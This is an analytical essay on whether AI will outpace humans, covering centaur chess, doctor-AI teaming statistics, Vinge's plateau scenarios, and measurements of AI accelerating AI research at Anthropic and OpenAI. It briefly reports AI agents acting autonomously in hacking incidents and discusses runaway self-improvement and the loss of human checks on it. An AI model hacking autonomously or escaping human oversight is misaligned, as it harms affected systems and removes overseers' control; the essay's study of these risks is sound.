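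Correspondence chess players have days for each move, which gives them more time to use their own judgement. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. An earlier champion, Hans Berliner, had twelve more wins than losses. As late as 2017, Edwards could beat strong opponents by finding moves whose value lay beyond the engines' search. Engines based on neural networks then closed most of these gaps, and strong events now regularly end without a single win. In one game, Edwards had a plan he thought would win, but it needed more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after fifty.

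One of the last human jobs in centaur chess was deciding which engine to trust when the engines disagreed. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program now makes that choice too.

Kasparov thought that matches between people and computers stopped being interesting after 2004, because the machines had become too strong. Teams of people and computers kept some advantage over computers alone for roughly another ten years, but had lost nearly all of it by 2017. Chess may exaggerate this loss, because the game seems to be a draw with good play on both sides, so near-perfect players draw even if one of them understands more. The search for new drugs has no such limit, so a small human contribution might still show in the results.

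### When to overrule a better machine

A person who is worse than a machine on average can still improve its results. Suppose an AI and a doctor each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about patients. The AI gets 90 right and the doctor gets 80. The doctor is right in 6 of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong, and so is right in 74 of the other 90 and wrong in 16. They therefore disagree in 22 cases, and the team's result depends on what the doctor does in those cases.

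| What the doctor does | AI errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrules it at every disagreement | 6 | 16 | 80 |
| Overrules it in 7 of the 22 | 3 | 4 | 89 |
| Overrules it only when it is wrong | 6 | 0 | 96 |

In the third row the doctor is twice as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, overruling half of the errors that could be caught and a quarter of the right answers in dispute. The team still does worse than the AI alone, because there are 16 right answers in dispute and only 6 errors that could be caught. To beat the AI, the team would need a doctor who is more than 16/6, or about 2.7, times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one.

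If the AI improves until it is right in 98 cases, while the doctor stays at 80 and knows the answer to one of the two remaining errors, the doctor can spoil 19 right answers and correct only one wrong one. Overriding the AI would then help only if the doctor's discernment were more than 19 to 1, and even perfect selection would add only one right answer. Roughly the same thing happened in chess. As engines improved, players had fewer errors to find and more good moves to spoil, even though they were no worse at judging engines.

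A team can do better by learning where the machine tends to fail, as Cramton and Stephen did with their engines. A doctor who knows that an AI is unreliable on, say, rare skin conditions can overrule it there and accept its answers elsewhere. Once the developers fix that weakness, the doctor has to learn where else the AI fails.

### Experiments outside chess

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

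As the doctor's example would suggest, the results behind the averages differed according to whether the people or the AI did better alone. When the people did better, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. Combinations also lost 0.27 in decision tasks, such as classifying an image or diagnosing a patient, and gained 0.19 in tasks of creating content, such as writing. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creative work was not clearly above zero and was based on only about a tenth of the effects. That gain is still plausible, because a writer can keep the good parts of a draft, while someone giving a diagnosis usually has to accept or reject the whole answer.

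These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them used systems much weaker than later language models. Trials published in 2025 tested some of those later models in medicine. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients described in written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The trial found no sign that including a doctor improved on the model's score, though it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

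In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Some of the gap arose because users often left out details the model needed. The experiment therefore partly tested how well people and models communicated, and a model that asked better questions might recover much of the difference without any change in its medical knowledge.

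Neither trial used a model as strong as those of 2026. A stronger model would probably leave doctors fewer errors to catch, though it might also explain its answers better, helping them see which to reject. Only trials that include the current model working alone can settle this. Many trials leave that arm out, so they can show whether AI helps doctors but not whether the doctors improve on what the model would do alone.

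### What a person can still contribute

The rules of chess fix the aim of the game, but outside chess someone has to decide what counts as success. A patient with advanced cancer may prefer six good months to twelve bad ones, and a more accurate diagnosis can't show that this is a mistake. Choosing aims is therefore the human contribution most likely to remain useful as machines improve, though this is an argument about values with little experimental support. Experiments that score answers against a key can't test it, because the researchers have already chosen the aim. People could also stop making this choice themselves. For example, a busy hospital might stop asking patients what they want if a machine could predict their wishes well.

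Local knowledge has more direct evidence behind it. Cramton and Stephen knew from a database which openings Dobrov usually played, and inferred from his slow replies that he had reached the end of his preparation. Chess leaves little room for this kind of knowledge because, as Kasparov observes, both players can see everything on the board. A nurse who notices that a patient has stopped eating may know something that isn't in any record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians examined the patients and a language model checked their notes. Clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This is good evidence for a division of labour in which the person gathers the facts, although the study did not test the AI alone. The person's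 advantage lasts only until someone gives the machine the same facts, through a camera, a sensor or a fuller record.

Responsibility depends least on skill. A hospital can discipline a doctor, a court can hold her liable, and a patient can demand her reasons. Because these arrangements depend on law and custom, they can continue however accurate the machine becomes. But the evidence that they improve decisions is weak. In the doctor's example, the score stays at 90 if she signs every answer the AI gives, and it could fall if she overrules the AI out of fear of blame. A doctor who is answerable for decisions she can no longer judge risks being blamed for results she has little control over.

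### Teams and Kurzweil's account

Chess engines improved faster than the people who worked with them. Each release was stronger, and players had to learn its habits, so they contributed a smaller share of the result even as they kept learning. The partnership stayed useful for about a decade after machines took the lead. That figure can't be carried over to medicine or science, where the facts are less complete and errors take longer to discover, but the chess case shows that Licklider's interim period of partnership can end within a working life.

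Players teamed up with engines to win competitions, and kept helping to choose the moves for as long as this won games. Once it no longer did, the teams became unnecessary. By 2014, Nickel notes, some centaurs were letting an engine play in their place when they had other obligations. Few employers would pay for a human partner they could replace so cheaply, unless they needed something from that person besides a better answer.

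The boundary between person and machine is clearer in a centaur team than in Kurzweil's merged mind, because an organiser can remove the player, let the engine continue alone and compare the scores to see whether the player still contributes. That comparison is much harder once the machine is part of someone's brain.

People who check a machine's work can hold back runaway improvement only while the machine makes enough errors to justify waiting for their approval. Chess players lost that role without anyone deciding to remove them. People who set a machine's aims and answer for its results could still stop it even if it outperforms them, but they and their rivals would have to accept slower or worse performance.

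## Vinge's futures in which machines never surpass people

Chess engines now play better than any person. If machines never became that good at most other work, people would remain the more capable partner and no singularity would follow. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) explored what such a future might be like. He still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. But almost by definition, nobody can plan for what comes after it, so he thought plans reaching more than fifty years ahead would matter mainly if it never happened.

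### Software that never catches up

In Vinge's scenario, there is no singularity because programmers never work out how to write the necessary software. He called the early years of this future the "Age of Failed Dreams". Companies and governments start ever larger projects to use the growing power of their hardware, and the projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. According to the Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, Vinge gave past examples from the FBI, the American tax agency and air traffic control. Attempts at total automation go worst. Human flight controllers occasionally let aircraft collide, but if software did the whole job, a single programming error could make a dozen collide at once.

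Buyers then lose interest in faster chips because nobody can use them properly, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years, ends even though engineers may not have reached a physical limit. Research in materials science stagnates too, partly because scientists no longer get new generations of computers. People are left with very good entertainment and some huge databases that no software can properly exploit.

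This reverses the law of accelerating returns, because a disappointing generation of tools delays the next one. Kurzweil's record of one kind of hardware replacing another doesn't rule this out, because a replacement can be physically possible but not worth paying for.

Two years earlier, in a talk at a computing conference, Vinge (2005) warned against trusting any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, and offered four scenarios instead. He based three of them on what can happen to exponential growth in hardware. It can collapse, as in "The Machines Stop", where a weakness shared by all semiconductors, such as their vulnerability to an electromagnetic pulse, disables almost everything at once. It can level off, which he called "Legacy Software Forever", or it can continue long enough to produce the singularity. The fourth scenario, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", needs only a few more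 years of hardware improvement and software that he called spectacular and malignant.

For the scenario in which growth levels off, Vinge half-jokingly proposed a "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software rises in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If hardware doubles in power every two years, it becomes 1,024 times as powerful in twenty years and about a million times as powerful in forty. Software's maximum effectiveness would rise by ten equal steps in each twenty-year period. Exponential growth in hardware would therefore give only linear growth in what people can do with it.

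### Three long-run paths

Vinge then asked what might happen over tens of thousands of years if people survived the twenty-first century without a singularity. In "A Return to MADness", countries go back to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it. Environmental stress, which a singularity might have relieved, makes war more likely. One "bad afternoon" sends the survivors back to the Stone Age, and humanity gradually dies out.

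"The Golden Age" is Vinge's best case. The population falls peacefully to about three billion, education and communication help ordinary people act more wisely than their elites, and everyone reaches a high standard of living. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly destroy civilisation and the survivors rebuild it, with help from archaeologists and people who salvage old software. He found this path much more plausible than the golden age, because enormous disasters eventually happen even to people who plan well. He admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep such collapses would be or how long recovery would take.

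His two main proposals follow from this ignorance. He wanted research into longer, healthier lives, because someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to care about that time and will one day remember the distant past. He also wanted self-sufficient settlements in space. Doctors can learn which habits are dangerous by following many patients for decades, but there is only one human civilisation, and a fatal mistake would end it. If one of several settlements made such a mistake, the others could survive and learn from it. Reaching orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, and he thought governments should make it at least ten times cheaper before starting any large human spaceflight programme. He conceded that cheap access to space is close to being a weapon of mass destruction.

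Neither proposal depends much on computers. A world in which machines stay less able than people still has nuclear weapons, and Vinge thought its chances of surviving the century might be worse.

### The symptoms in 2026

Vinge expected software to remain the work of software engineers. Engineers still direct most of it, but AI tools now routinely write code for training new models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In 2005 he had listed "programming as an exercise in training/teaching" among the features of software close to a singularity, and that phrase fairly describes how developers make large language models.

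The evidence on large automation projects is more mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many enterprises are struggling to adopt AI, and that experts expect only limited use of self-driving vehicles in 2030. But some of the best-known failures of 2026 were failures to control AI agents, which Vinge's account does not predict. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* mentions several hacking incidents in which agents acted autonomously. An agent has to be quite capable to cause such incidents.

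Demand for hardware has risen enormously. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. He also tracked how much each company expected to invest over the whole year, in billions of dollars:

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in July | Forecast in October |
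|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft lowered its forecast because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less. The chip maker NVIDIA reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, up 103% in a year, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its newest platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Manufacturers are clearly not limiting production for lack of buyers. A more recent forecast has failed in the same way. The "Plateau" scenario of CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* has American investment in AI stalling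 in 2026.

Vinge imagined research stagnating because scientists lacked new generations of computers, but those computers keep arriving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems that designed new proteins for medical use, which laboratories later validated. Vinge also imagined vast stores of data without the software to use them, but developers now train models on nearly all the high-quality text on the public internet and are looking for more.

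His last symptom still holds in part. Nobody has built a general assembler, a machine that could make almost anything from molecules, and people still direct the research that produces new AI models. But the claim that software would never make good use of better hardware has proved false. Anyone who expects machines to remain less able than people now has to argue that methods that have worked very well will stop working, or become too expensive, before machines catch up.

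### The plateau that can still be argued

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI progress by 2030 could plausibly range from a plateau to rapid acceleration, and there is little agreement among experts about which outcome is most likely. The report uses four scenarios from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

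- If progress stalls, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours, but people still have to give it detailed instructions and check its work. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
- If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant that still can't reliably learn new skills. The discovery of antibiotics slowed in this way after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones.
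- If progress continues, AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month.
- If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* likewise includes a slowdown, called "Slow Burn", among the futures policymakers should prepare for. Both sets of scenarios show that informed people have not ruled out a plateau, but not that one is likely.

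A plateau could come from a shortage of data. The public internet holds roughly ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text. Developers can add images and video, or have models generate new examples. Generated examples work well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but errors can build up from one generation of models to the next in fields such as strategic planning. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, who argues that many skills exist only as unrecorded experience, and that collecting it would take months or years. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought replies that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, so learning from far less data must be possible. His example doesn't show that anyone will soon know how to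 build a machine that learns this way. The two sides mostly disagree about timing, with sceptics suggesting five years, twenty or longer, so even Reed's argument supports a long delay better than a permanent limit.

Shortages of power and chips look less likely to stop progress this decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and that American construction can probably support runs of around 10, so the upper end of that range would be a problem. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, but chip production could still allow training with 100,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, ten times more than the current trend requires. Supply is still tight. NVIDIA's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because it signed long-term contracts for memory.

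Money is the more serious limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million, and the computation they use has grown about fivefold a year. If computation gets cheaper as Kurzweil expects, a dollar will buy twice as much every sixteen months, or 1.68 times as much each year. To keep up the growth in computation, spending on the largest run would still have to grow about threefold a year (5/1.68). It would reach about $39 billion after four years and $1 trillion after seven, more than the four companies' total planned investment for 2026. Kurzweil's price trend therefore can't sustain the recent growth in training by itself. Investors would also have to keep paying more, or developers would have to get more from each computation.

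Some investors are already nervous. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (the cash left after running costs and investment) fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) adds that growth in Google's advertising and Amazon's online shops has slowed, and that Google earns less from searches answered by AI. But Google's cloud sales more than doubled in a year, so customers are paying for computing on a large scale. It is much less clear whether they will earn enough from it to keep buying. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a study that found scaling was reaching its limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way".

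Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in computation would affect AI progress. They measured progress by the time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computation. Using OpenAI's own projection of its computing, they found that AI would manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the earlier trend continued. The slowdown delays progress in this model but doesn't stop it, and the result depends on an assumption that better software can't keep progress accelerating without more hardware.

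The best evidence that AI progress has not plateaued is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead. The figure is less certain than this interval implies, because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the claim about bottlenecks. But even the lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean that progress had not slowed.

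Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers the best evidence for slower progress. Data from OpenAI and Google on their internal work show AI completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so he and METR measured different things at different companies, and both could be right. His evidence counts against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but a few months of slow growth doesn't show that progress has levelled off.

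### After the machines stop improving

If machines stopped improving, people could still change how they use them. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, but airlines kept finding new passengers and routes. Vinge borrowed "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights nobody is making grows exponentially, because knowledge accumulates faster than people can absorb it. A plateau in machine capability might give people time to catch up. He also joked that programmers might finally rewrite a century of bad software.

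In this future, change comes less from better machines than from people learning to use the ones they have. Kurzweil relies on tools that build better tools, but here that process weakens because each improvement costs more or earns less. People and machines also stay distinct for a very long time. Kurzweil's merger of the two needs molecular robots, and Vinge thought advances of that kind probably would not arrive without something like AI. He still thought the species might become something greater in 20,000 or 50,000 years.

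A shortage of data or money would prevent a runaway without any agreement to stop it. Competition, which Vinge expected to defeat any ban, can't produce data that don't exist, though it gives every company a reason to look for methods that need less. But nobody controls this kind of limit, and a plateau that had lasted for decades could end suddenly if someone found a way to train a machine on as little experience as a teenager needs to learn to drive.

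## AI that speeds up AI research without running away

AI systems may themselves find a way around the shortage of data. They already do a growing share of the work in building new AI systems, and I. J. Good expected such a loop to leave human intelligence far behind. Some writers accept that the loop exists but doubt that it will run away, because they expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last, so that even a much better researcher makes only steady progress.

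### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks their reasoning into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To write that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought people were unlikely to understand the brain in detail by 2045, because neuroscience had barely begun and would have to speed up massively.

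In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves say that the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because every closer look shows more variation. They call this the complexity brake. Kurzweil, by contrast, had claimed that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate when he wrote.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. His main answer about the brain was that its design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and that roughly half of that concerns the brain, so the design is shorter than many computer programs. This limits the design's length but doesn't make it easy to understand, since a few lines of code can produce behaviour that takes mathematicians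 years to explain.

The developers of large language models took the last of Allen's routes, building from scratch with little help from neuroscience, so a slowdown in brain research has not held them back. Allen's general idea could still apply to AI research, where the easy improvements may also be made first. Both men could then be partly right. Better tools can make researchers more productive while the remaining problems get harder, and the pace of progress would depend on which happens faster.

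### Lambert's frictions

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, returned to the complexity brake in 2026. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he agrees that AI is speeding up AI development. But a runaway would also require models to keep improving models, with each gain larger than the last and no loss of efficiency in the process. Lambert expects friction to weaken all three, and thinks that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

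Part of the friction arises because agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data. A leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and a change that improves one can damage another. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, is in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the design of models, but it never changed his job.

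Adding more agents helps less and less. A researcher with three or four agents gets much more done, but few people could usefully direct 30 or 40, and fewer still could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert illustrates these diminishing returns with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that says the part of a job that can't be split up limits how fast the whole job can go. If agents can split 90% of a project between them, ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast as one and a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, but no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast. By the same arithmetic, Licklider could reach at most 6.7 times his old speed.

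Lambert's last friction is political. Managers decide which projects get chips, and he doubts that a company would give agents billions of dollars of computing for experiments that no person oversees. He admits that this slows things down only a little.

Some of these frictions are more durable than others. The comparison with AutoML is weak because, as Lambert says, language models have already changed researchers' jobs. The limit from Amdahl's law rises whenever agents learn to do more of the work. If they took over half of the remaining 10%, the maximum speedup would double from ten times to twenty. The limit lasts only where steps have to happen in sequence, such as waiting for a long training run to finish. Lambert still expects large effects, and he thinks AI could soon count as AGI in the loose sense of replacing most remote workers.

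### A model of the loop

Economists who study growth have a simple equation for a contest between better researchers and harder problems. Applied to AI, it is:

*growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)*

Here *A* is the capability of AI, *S* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* gives the returns to effort. If *λ* = 0.5, doubling the effort makes growth only 1.41 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* = 1, a system twice as capable improves at half the percentage rate, unless research effort goes up.

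While people do the research, *S* depends on hiring and budgets. Once AI does it, *S* rises with *A*. In the simplest case, *S* equals *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes *c × A^(λ−β)*. If *λ* is smaller than *β*, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If *λ* equals *β*, *A* grows exponentially. The growth rate rises only if *λ* is larger than *β*, in which case *A* follows a hyperbolic curve.

A modest difference in the exponent *λ* can determine whether growth in capability slows down or explodes. Suppose that *β* = 1 and the first doubling of capability takes a year. With *λ* = 0.5, each doubling takes 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as long as the last. With *λ* = 1.2, each takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years.

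Research also needs chips, because both people and AI systems must run experiments to test their ideas. Suppose thinking and chips each contribute half, so that *S = A^0.5 × C^0.5*, where *C* is the supply of chips. If *C* is fixed and *λ* = 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to *A^(0.6−1)*, or *A^(−0.4)*. Each doubling then takes 1.32 times as long as the last, even though *λ* is still larger than *β*. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, research effort stops rising once the chips are fully in use. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, so capability grows in a straight line, much as Lambert expects.

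| Returns to effort (λ) | Supply of chips | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | As many as needed | 1.41 | 75 years |
| 1.2 | As many as needed | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 1.2 | Fixed; thinking can partly replace them | 1.32 | 47 years |
| 1.2 | Fixed; nothing can replace them | 2 | 1,023 years |

In reality the supply of chips keeps growing. If it grows by a steady percentage and thinking can partly replace chips, capability ends up growing 1.5 times as fast as the chip supply. Before AI, with a fixed number of human researchers, capability would have grown 0.6 times as fast as the chip supply. Progress therefore becomes 2.5 times as fast when AI takes over the research, and then stays at that pace.

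A runaway and a lasting but limited speed-up therefore look alike at first. The only way to tell them apart is to see whether the pace of progress keeps rising after AI does most of the research, and no company has reached that point.

### What AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly exaggerates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

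Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that with eight times as much code, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's effective output in every version of his model. He gives this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. He also assumes that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as 800 fixes that Claude made in April to reduce one kind of error. That work has some value, but probably less per line than the code engineers chose to write when their time was scarce.

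Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In a more open project, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own results and the results of training the stronger model on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Lambert would predict roughly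 this of agents that pursue a single score.

The evidence about judgement is thinner. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what to do next. Its best model made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly and used another copy of Claude as the judge. The rise is more informative than either figure, since Anthropic tested each model on the same moments.

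Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Naam points out that, in the same data, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

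Naam used OpenAI's earlier figures to estimate that its agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Judging by benchmarks, one of OpenAI's models of that period would reach the same reliability on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. On tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help 86% of the time. If failures were independent and nobody corrected them, an agent with that success rate would complete ten tasks in a row only 22% of the time. That figure is too low because agents can often notice and repair their own mistakes, but automated research would require many more than ten tasks in a row.

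OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that trade would break even if the agents made each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but researchers had to weigh the agents against something they value, which they don't have to do when asked about productivity.

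OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates High for AI self-improvement. No model released outside the company had met that threshold before, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Sol, which the card also covers, does not meet it. OpenAI gave both models its Critical rating for cybersecurity but not for self-improvement. The High rating is OpenAI's judgement of what Astra can do and doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research now goes.

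### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR's researchers studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training computation, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

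The estimate of 1.9 behind this conclusion depends on which models METR counted. METR combined many benchmarks into one index and compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded its newest unreleased models, was 1.7. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

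METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely contributes fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is the most dramatic figure and also the least reliable. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a gain in one person's productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised one of Anthropic's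 staff surveys because the sample was small, because of how the questions were framed, and because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, credits his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only in smaller part to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He gives no breakdown, and the two companies may differ, but his view is a reason not to apply METR's 80% to the whole industry.

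METR's report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted it, and the redactions make the 80% figure as hard to check as the claim about bottlenecks. METR says Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the causes would give rivals a roadmap. He has a point, although the company was also preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Readers can examine the trend in benchmark scores, but they have to take METR's word on its causes, which matter more to the question of a runaway.

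METR's access did provide one useful check on Anthropic's public statements. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version put the factor just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

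### How strong the loop is

Naam estimates from current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, a 10% gain in capability now leads to a further gain of 1% to 2%, through the research that the better AI makes possible. That gain leads to a smaller one, and so on, for a total of 11.1% to 12.5%. AI would therefore progress only 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast as it would without the loop.

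METR's figures imply a stronger loop. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. That would mean a 10% gain leads to a further 4.2% gain, so the loop would need to be about 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself. If progress is instead 1.4 times as fast, the lower estimate, the loop would need to be about 4 times stronger.

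On both sets of figures, the loop is well short of the strength it would need to run away, but the calculation assumes that the speed-up has settled. If Anthropic's pace is still rising because its newest models have only begun to affect its research, the loop is already stronger than the calculation suggests. Its strength also changes as AI takes over more of the work, so a measurement from 2026 may not hold in 2028.

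### The case for a runaway

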